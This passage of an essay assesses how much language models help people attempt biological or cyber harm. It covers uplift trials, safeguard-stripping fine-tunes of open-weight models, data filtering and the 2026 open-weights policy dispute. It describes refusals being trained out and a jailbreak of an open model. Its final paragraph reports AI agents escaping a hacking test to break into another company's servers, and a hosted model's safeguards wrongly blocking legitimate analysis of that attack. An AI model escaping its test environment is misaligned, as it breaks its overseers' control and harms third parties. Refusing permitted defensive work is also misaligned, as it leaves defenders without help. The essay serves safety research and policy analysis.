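|---|---|
| 0.6 at all eight | 1.7% |
| 0.7 at all eight | 5.8% |
| 0.6 at seven, 0.05 at one hands-on step | 0.14% |
| 0.9 at seven, 0.05 at one hands-on step | 2.4% |
| Certain success at seven, 0.05 at one hands-on step | 5% |

In a project with eight steps, raising the chance of success at each step from 0.6 to 0.7 more than triples the chance of finishing, because the gains compound. An improvement that is hard to detect in a test of one step could therefore matter a lot over a whole project.

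When one step is very hard, excellent advice on the other seven makes a project 17 times as likely to succeed, but it still fails almost 98 times in 100. Even perfect advice on those seven could not raise the chance of success above 5%. The multiplier supports the tutor view, and the 5% ceiling supports the library view, but neither figure means much without the number of people who try. Out of 1,000 attempts, about one would succeed without the advice and about 24 with it. Sandbrink adds that more people may try if AI makes a laboratory feat seem achievable, which would raise the number of successes even if nobody's odds improved.

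The least realistic assumption is that the steps are independent. A careful, well-trained person tends to do better at every step than a careless one. If half the people who tried had a 0.9 chance of success at each step and the other half had a 0.3 chance, the average would still be 0.6, but about 22% of them would finish instead of 1.7%, nearly all from the skilled half. A model's advice can also link the steps, since a wrong assumption early in a conversation may spoil everything that follows from it.

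The example also allows only one attempt at each step, while real projects usually allow more. With three independent tries at each step, a chance of 0.6 becomes 0.936, and the person finishes 59% of the time. Starting from 0.7, the person finishes 80% of the time. The better advice now improves the chance of finishing by only about a third, because retries already make success at each step likely without it. Retries also remove the ceiling. Twenty tries at the hands-on step, at 0.05 each, give a 64% chance of at least one success.

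This holds only if the person can tell that a try has failed, has the means to try again, and doesn't attract attention in the meantime. A novice who cannot recognise failure gains little from repeating a step, so being able to diagnose errors may help more than starting with better instructions. If the person also learns something from each failure, the odds improve with each try, and a fixed 0.05 chance of success per try is too low.

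### Why nobody can read the answers in advance

A text contains a fixed set of statements. The American biosecurity board could read both bird flu manuscripts before it voted, and Judge Warren could read Morland's article before he ruled on it. They may have misjudged the danger, but they knew which words they were judging. A model instead generates statements in response to questions, and nobody has ever listed all the statements it could produce.

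Shalizi explains why a model can respond to questions that aren't in its training data. It is a probability model of text, and its output is a sample of what might plausibly follow the user's words. To estimate what might follow, it treats different-looking passages as similar where the training data suggest that the differences don't matter. A new question therefore gets a sensible-looking reply. Because the reply is a sample, the same question may get a different reply each time.

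Calling the model a library doesn't avoid the problem, because a model composes text on request, while a card catalogue can only direct a reader to books that somebody has already written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a mere tool for transmitting culture could still produce entirely new text. They imagine a crude program that replaces any name in a sentence with another at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if no human has ever thought of it. They go on to question the library view, because models also seem to invent names for things they have just made up, but their point about new sentences holds either way.

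Developers cannot review every possible request to a model. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 different twenty-word sequences. Even if only one in a trillion trillion made sense, 10^36 would remain, and the reply to each could also depend on the earlier conversation. Amodei writes that millions of people talk to Claude, Anthropic's model, about such varied subjects that nobody could list every necessary safeguard in advance. Anthropic therefore trains Claude mostly on general principles, with a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons.

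Hagendorff wrote in 2019 that the hazard could be a machine-learning application itself or its outputs. This distinction doesn't matter for a book, which has no outputs beyond its text. But a model's developer has to judge the application from a sample of its outputs. If testers find no dangerous answer, they have shown only that their own questions did not produce one.

Interactive models can also leave defenders without warning. Defenders can read a dangerous paper as easily as attackers can, and start preparing. But a model may give a dangerous answer to one person in a private conversation, and unless someone is monitoring it, nobody else will learn that the answer exists.

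## What trials have found about help to people without expertise

Researchers can measure what people can do with a model, even though its developer cannot read every answer it might give. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task when they have a model, compared with a stated alternative such as internet search. Most attempts to measure uplift concern biology, where one person's success at a harmful task could do the most harm.

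### Uplift compared with what

Suppose 9 in 100 untrained people complete a laboratory project with a new model's help. Whether that is alarming depends on how many of them would have completed it without the model. The figures below are invented.

| What people would otherwise use | Chance of success without the new model | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 9 times |
| Internet search | 6% | 1.5 times |
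| Last year's model | 8% | 1.1 times |

All three ratios are correct. The first exaggerates what the model adds, because almost anyone can search the internet. The last is useful to a developer deciding on a single release, but it can hide a trend. Ten releases in a row that each raised the chance of success by 12% would together triple it, even though each increase would look harmless on its own.

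Internet search has changed as a baseline, because search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results. Researchers who want an internet-only group have to turn these summaries off. Their trials then measure how much language models as a whole add to search without AI, which may be much more than the next model will add to the models people already have.

Uplift is only one part of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing sources and tools allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for assessing marginal risk. An analyst first describes the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then works out how large the risk already is, and then which defences exist. The fourth step is to look for evidence of the risk the models add. The analyst then considers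 how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied these steps to seven studies of how people might misuse open-weight models, and found six of the assessments incomplete. They wrote that this didn't make the six studies wrong, but that none of them could show an increase in risk by itself. They also warned against assuming that a hosted model is a safe alternative, because an open-weight model adds less risk by comparison if the hosted model's safeguards often fail.

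The framework leaves out the benefits of a release, as its creators acknowledge, and it cannot cover threats nobody has thought of. But it explains how a model could provide a large uplift on some steps while posing only a small marginal risk, as in the eight-step project, where one very hard step limited the value of good advice on the rest.

### The first studies

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 17 people, from complete novices to graduate students in synthetic biology, to spend one to three hours finding out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus while openly stating that they meant harm. Each participant questioned two versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2, one with Meta's safeguards and one that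 developers outside Meta had tuned to answer anything. The version with safeguards almost always refused, while the other almost always tried to help. Nobody gathered enough information to obtain the virus, though one person came very close.

The exercise had no internet-only group. Every participant could use both models and search the web, so the results show what removing the safeguards changed, but not whether either model was more useful than a search engine. Gopal and colleagues also found that the altered model could provide all the key information in less than an hour, but they questioned it themselves and already knew what to ask and which answers to ignore.

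One reply to the familiar objection that all this information was already online is that a model makes it much easier to find and understand. Testing that claim requires comparing people who use a model with people who have only the internet.

Two studies published in January 2024 compared people using a language model with people using only the internet. RAND, an American think-tank, had small teams plan a hypothetical biological attack and found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. Kapoor and colleagues cited both studies as evidence that language models did not significantly increase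 access to dangerous information, and added that information might not be the main obstacle to an attack.

RAND's teams used the public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so safeguards may have lowered the teams' scores, whereas OpenAI gave its participants a research version that refused less often. Both studies used models that are now more than two years old.

### Tests that models take alone

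By 2025, the models were outperforming specialists on some written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety and two universities. Its questions are about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, and the answers are meant to be hard to find online. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%. The group that wrote the test also did the scoring, so the figures did not come from the companies that sell the models.

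The experts' score looks low partly because each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model has to pick out all the true ones. Someone who judged each of six statements correctly 78% of the time would get all six right only about 23% of the time. At 87% accuracy per statement, that would rise to about 43%. A model can therefore double the experts' score by being somewhat more reliable on each statement.

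Scores have since risen. The latest models score between 55% and 61%, about the same as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Developers do not always use the whole test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports results for only the 107 of 279 questions that need no images, and warns that the result should not be treated as a score on the full test.

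Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from pieces of genetic material. Like the virology test, this is evidence about what models can write, but a novice would still have to ask for the right protocol, notice any mistakes in it and carry it out.

### Novices answering written questions

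Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mainly from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that need no laboratory in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical training but little experience of biology experiments, did longer programming tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Each person in this group usually did one task, either with language models or with only the internet.

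Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, was 2.63 to 6.87, so even its low end is a large effect. On three of the four problem sets that had scores from experts using the internet, the novices with models did better than the experts. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had plenty of time. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

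The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. Hindustan Times reports that novices with models averaged 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test. That was above the experts' score but well below the 43.8% that o3, one of the models the novices could use, had reached by itself. The novices must have asked poor questions, rejected good answers or relied on weaker models.

That is little comfort, because a novice who had simply copied the best model's answer would have scored higher, and people may learn to do so. Only ten people answered the written questions, and everyone knew which condition they were in. But these weaknesses don't easily explain a fourfold difference, which is much larger than anything RAND or OpenAI found with 2023 models.

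### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Before 2026, public studies of novices doing hands-on biology with a model had ten participants or fewer, or lasted only a short time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger study. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025. The study's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

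The researchers recruited 153 people who had at most two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous requests or answers.

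The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was not dangerous. Staff told them what to achieve, but they had to work out the method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat a task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

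The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed three core tasks: keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed them.

The models seem to have helped more with the earlier stages. In the cell task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. This second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because attendance was not randomly assigned and the researchers tested several tasks, which makes a chance result more likely. People with models also finished the cell task about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22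 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

### Four successes against five

The main result depends on the nine people who succeeded. One more success in the group with models would have made the numbers equal, and two more would have put that group ahead. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to models multiplying it by more than two and a half.

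The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8% of people to complete the core tasks with the internet and 40.4% with models, many more than did. At the actual success rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be statistically significant.

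The trial can rule out a very large effect, at least for the models of mid-2025, but it is too weak to show that models don't help novices. If 40% of the novices using those models had completed the core tasks, about 31 people would have finished instead of four, and chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers made a second estimate that they had not planned. They used a Bayesian model, which combines an initial assumption with data to give a probability for each possible answer. They pooled all five tasks, so that tasks with many successes helped to estimate the effect on tasks with few. The estimated uplift on a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times, with a 95% probability that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62. The probability that AI models help at all was 85.5%.

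The figure of 1.42 is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but it assumes the five tasks are similar enough to pool. Readers also can't simply multiply it along a chain of tasks, even though the calculation for the eight-step project might suggest doing so. For the three core tasks together, the same model gave an uplift of only 1.32 times, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35.

Experts and people with strong forecasting records had also expected more. In a companion survey, they predicted success rates of 12% with the internet and 27% with models. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently thought that much of the danger depends on things other than a novice's laboratory skill.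 Their forecasts of the trial's results were too high, which is a reason for caution about their outbreak forecast.

### Why the written and laboratory results differ

The novices in the written study and those in the laboratory used models of the same generation, so newer models cannot explain why one group improved fourfold and the other hardly at all. Hong and colleagues suggest that the written tests partly explain the gap. Experts write the questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant facts. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which facts are relevant or recognise a wrong answer.

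The participants' behaviour fits this explanation. Participants with models sent them an average of 23 requests a day, but those who used them more did no better at the cell task, and 40% never uploaded an image. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them increasingly believed that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, presumably because videos can show manual techniques.

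However, tacit knowledge explains less than one might expect. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep cells alive, a skill that beginners usually learn from a mentor and that the researchers had expected to be hard. Assembling DNA was much harder, even though the first step, choosing the right pieces and a method for joining them, can be done on a computer.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), of SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks to see what had gone wrong with that task. Sixty people in the group with models had requested materials, and according to the original analysis, 56 of them had requested the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to be the main obstacle.

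The notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested the right pieces of DNA along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original figures. Many of the others had started with a plan that could not work, and the models had often given wrong advice. Joe Torres, who helped lead the original trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

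The 41% may overstate how easy the laboratory work was, because people who chose the right pieces were probably more careful in general. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the argument that the need for tacit knowledge will keep protecting people as models improve. Better models can correct bad advice about DNA sequences without teaching anyone hands-on laboratory skills.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and are better at handling badly written questions. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. That is likely, but testing a new model on an old problem doesn't show how a beginner would use its answer, or what would go wrong next.

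No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published by early November 2026. One difficulty is that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles, as someone who worked on the 2025 trial wrote in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The participants in that trial finished in August 2025, and the results came out the following February, after the companies had released newer models. Citing the trial as evidence about current models assumes that more than a year of progress made no difference.

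The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project or hide anything. These omissions probably made success easier than it would be for someone working in secret. But a determined person could take longer than eight weeks and study at home, which the trial's rules did not allow.

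### Trained people and the developers' thresholds

Models may help experts in neighbouring fields more than they help novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift depends on what users already know, and that these experts may use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. They can describe a problem properly and notice a bad answer, which the novices in the laboratory often could not do. But there are far fewer such experts than novices, and few of them want to hurt anyone.

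Much of the evidence about trained people comes from the developers. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a trial in which biologists with doctoral-level training wrote plans for a demanding biological task. Those with models averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but the assessors judged that even the best plans were not fully workable. Only 33 people took part, and they did not produce any biological material.

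Developers use such trials to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their own rules call for stronger safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Being unable to rule out such help is a much weaker finding than having shown it. A developer that adds safeguards on this basis will sometimes treat a model as dangerous when it isn't, but it doesn't have to wait for a laboratory trial that takes eight weeks to run and months to analyse.

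Anthropic has separate thresholds for known chemical or biological weapons and for novel ones. In June 2026, its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. It treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons.

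The statement about Mythos 5 is compatible with the laboratory trial because it concerns a later model and people with money and probably trained staff, who could avoid many of the mistakes that stopped the novices. But it is Anthropic's judgement of its own product, based largely on tests it designed or commissioned. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details private, since a detailed account of a dangerous task would itself be an information hazard, but this secrecy also prevents outside scientists from repeating the tests.

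## Copied weights and the safeguards that survive copying

The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial used hosted models, which the companies running them could have withdrawn the next day. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that option, because weights are a file that people can copy for almost nothing. Nobody can collect every copy of a popular model, any more than they could have collected every copy of *The Progressive*'s November 1979 issue.

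Every copy of a model can do what the original did, including suggest why an experiment failed, whereas a copied book can't respond to its reader. Whoever holds the weights can also train the model further or connect it to tools that didn't exist when it was released. Testing a model before publishing its weights therefore shows the developer only what that version can do, and someone else's version may be able to do more a year later.

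The developer also can't see how people use a copied model. When Anthropic found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", it banned and reported the accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic could do this because the conversations ran on its own service, whereas someone who runs an open model on their own computer has no account for the developer to ban.

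The developer also can't correct a fault in copies it doesn't hold. The security company Mindgard found a way past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and told Moonshot, but had heard nothing back when CBS News reported the case. Even a quick fix would reach only people who use Moonshot's own service or choose to download a new version, and anyone who wants to exploit the fault will keep the old one.

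Withdrawing a model achieves little once people have copied its weights. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, people discovered after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but it still circulates widely. The harm comes from the images themselves, so this is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, but a model that gave out dangerous knowledge would be just as hard to recall.

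Customers value open weights partly because nobody can take them back. A hospital or a bank can run a downloaded model without sending its records to anyone or worrying that the supplier will change the model or close its account. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under a licence that let anyone modify it and use it commercially, and Inc. Russia counts this openness among the main reasons for the company's popularity. A developer that kept a way to switch off dangerous copies could also switch off any other copy.

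Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the refusals its developer trained into it. CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed under a search term for such altered copies on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. An open model's refusal rate at release is therefore a poor measure of how much it could help someone determined to do harm. Before releasing the weights, the developer has to estimate what other people could modify the model to do.

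### Testing the most harmful version

OpenAI attempted such an estimate before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe retraining the larger of the two gpt-oss versions to be as harmful as they could make it. They point out that earlier developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests, which measures only the published version.

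OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. In this role, they first trained the model to stop refusing requests, with little or no loss of general ability. They then trained one copy further in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in hacking, on practice problems from security competitions. They used OpenAI's best training methods, which few outsiders could match, and didn't publish the altered weights.

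OpenAI rates a model's biological ability High if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A written test can't measure this directly, so Wallace and colleagues compared the altered, worst-case version of gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. If the altered version was no more capable than o3, it was presumably below High too.

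On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge and scored lower on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. The altered model answered long written questions very well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored below o3 on every hacking test. Neither model could complete any of five simulated attacks on a computer network without hints.

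The extra training hardly improved the hacking results. The model had rarely failed for lack of specialist knowledge. More often it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional-level competition problems. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network probably couldn't.

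The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, to find out how much the release would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the three scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. The retrained version of gpt-oss was generally the most capable, by small margins. But the researchers hadn't retrained the Chinese models, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was.

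OpenAI researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological help available from open models but would not significantly advance it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the version retrained for them did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability threshold in biology, chemistry or hacking, and OpenAI published the weights.

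The study is a much better guide to the danger of an open model than a count of its refusals, but it has weaknesses. Its argument depends on OpenAI having correctly judged o3, a product it sells. By then OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology, so o3 was some way behind the company's best. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Wallace and colleagues admit that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model, for instance by restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data.

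The estimate also becomes less reliable over time, because the released weights stay the same while retraining methods and tools improve. A hosted model's developer can repeat its tests every few months and tighten the safeguards if the results change, but OpenAI could not tighten the safeguards on downloaded copies of gpt-oss if it found in 2027 that the model was easier to adapt for harmful use than it had thought.

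Many small increases in risk from one release to the next can add up, so Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk. They expected even small open models might eventually reach the High level. A developer that ran the same study and got a worse result would have to withhold the weights or find a safeguard that retraining can't remove.

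### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove because the weights still contain the knowledge that the model refuses to share. If a model never learned a subject, removing its refusals can't expose that knowledge, in the original or in any copy. An attacker would have to teach the model the subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers came from EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several language models from scratch, all with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. One model was trained on the full collection of text, and the others on versions with most of the documents on dual-use biology removed.

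To find those documents, the researchers flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a gentler version, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents used in the last phase and put back those it classified as harmless. Filtering with the classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, so the extra computing is not a good reason for a developer to skip it.

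O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology, chosen to be related to dangerous knowledge without being dangerous. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version that didn't show the model the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

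The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on 305 million tokens of scientific text about those subjects. Other researchers had undone earlier safeguards for open models within several hundred steps of such training, and often far fewer. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles, as a company might when adapting a model to its business, didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous material.

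Ten thousand training steps is still a modest amount of work, and took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands, but they think finding good training text would be harder. The collection they used, together with its test questions and its counterparts for other subjects, had cost its makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. These obstacles would stop most amateurs, but probably not a government or a wealthy group with its own biologists.

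An attacker can also give the model the missing text instead of retraining it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied text. A model connected to a search engine could find such text by itself.

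This weakness matters less than it may seem, at least for novices. The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the summary in front of them, so the test shows that a filtered model can still find answers in a text it is given. It doesn't show that the model could explain why an experiment failed in a subject excluded from its training data, which is help a tutor could give but a library couldn't. A novice would also have to know which paper to supply. An expert would find that easier but needs the model less. However, O'Brien and colleagues didn't test whether filtering would have reduced anyone's success in a laboratory, and their models were too weak to be much use there.

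Filtering may also work less well on larger models, because they may infer missing facts from the biology that remains. The gpt-oss study gives some reason to doubt filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of that model's training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had not produced "easy wins". But training on half as much text about a subject is very different from training on almost none, so the two results can both be right. They suggest that a developer has to remove nearly all of the relevant text, along with a good deal of harmless text on closely related topics.

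Such thorough filtering makes a model less useful to researchers who study the same viruses to make vaccines. The developer of a hosted model can reduce this problem by connecting the model to a database of the missing material for trusted users only. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model's ability to use supplied text, a weakness in an open model, would then be an advantage. A developer who releases the weights can't give trusted users different access from everyone else.

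### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering doesn't work for everything developers want to remove. Other researchers have trained models on text without insults and other toxic material, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than ordinary ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise scientific facts because they come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude, or to comply with a harmful request, doesn't depend on any particular document.

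Hacking is closer to the second case. Some of it is specialist knowledge that a filter could catch, but much of the skill is understanding a program and noticing where it does something its writer didn't intend. Programmers need the same skill to fix their own mistakes, and companies buy AI models largely to write and repair code. In the gpt-oss study, extra training in hacking hardly improved a model that was held back by its general abilities, which suggests that removing hacking material from a model with better general abilities may not weaken it much.

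Moonshot removed data related to hacking from the text and practice tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, but kept general programming. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The restricted model failed twice as often, but it still did better than its predecessor. No outsider has verified the figures. If they are right, filtering cancelled only part of the improvement over the previous model, whereas the biology filter had reduced models to guessing.

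Other Chinese companies made similar announcements that autumn. Tencent released its open model Hy4 on 4 November, and The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* quotes a company statement about the risks of advanced cyber and biological abilities. Tencent had limited the model's security training to defensive material and left out texts on subjects such as penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. This exclusion shows how hard it is to separate defence from attack, because penetration testing is defensive work.

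The evidence about Alibaba is thinner. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba's recent models, like those of Tencent and Moonshot, have weaker offensive and better defensive abilities, but they give no test scores for Alibaba or Tencent. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) repeats the claim from the same Bloomberg report, so it isn't independent confirmation. As a simpler precaution, Alibaba also announced the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without publishing the full version's weights.

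All three companies had a reason to publicize their restraint. On 16 October the Chinese commerce ministry had published a draft that would ban or restrict the export of 40 technologies, including AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and that might limit the use abroad of models it considers "world-leading". The draft was not yet in force when the companies acted, but a firm that releases its weights publicly would want to show that they contain no such tool. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI security company Fangcun AI, told reporters that removing offensive material from training was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, and for hacking that is probably the most anyone can claim for it.

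Before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Z.AI, another Chinese developer, carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. This head start, which is possible with software but not with viruses, can remove some of the danger before anyone downloads the model. But it covers only the flaws that Z.AI found and the owners repaired, and people can still use copies of the model to search for others.

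### The dispute of July 2026

The limits of these precautions became a political question in the summer of 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and reports followed that US officials might restrict American companies' use of Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging the government not to restrict open models prematurely. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day. The number soon passed 70 and had reached 235 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) described the letter in *Open letters about AI development*.

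The signatories conceded that developers can't control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argued that a ban would still be the wrong response, because attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need models of comparable ability. Hosted models aren't safe by default either, they argued, because people can break into or misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If a few companies hold all the best models, a failure at one of them affects everyone. Open models let many more people look for faults and develop safeguards, as has happened with open-source software. The signatories also argued that open models lower prices and keep customers from depending on a single supplier.

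Dario Amodei replied three days later on Anthropic's website. He denied ever wanting a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer, because the people likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses. He wanted the government to require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. In his view, those tests should show whether an open model adds to the risk and whether its developer can reduce that risk.

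He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample was biology, where he feared that capable models might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and produce Covid vaccines.

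Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells the processors needed to run open models, and Microsoft rents out computing power. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and its critics accused it of disparaging cheaper competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, had warned that stricter scrutiny of open models could let the largest companies shape the rules in their favour, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). OpenAI signed after the letter was published, although The Decoder reported that the company was said to still be lobbying against open weights. These financial interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to look for cases that test them.

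In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face wanted to investigate with an advanced hosted model, but The Indian Express reports that the model's safeguards blocked its requests because they misclassified analysis of the attack as an attempt to carry one out. The company then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, which it could run as it liked.

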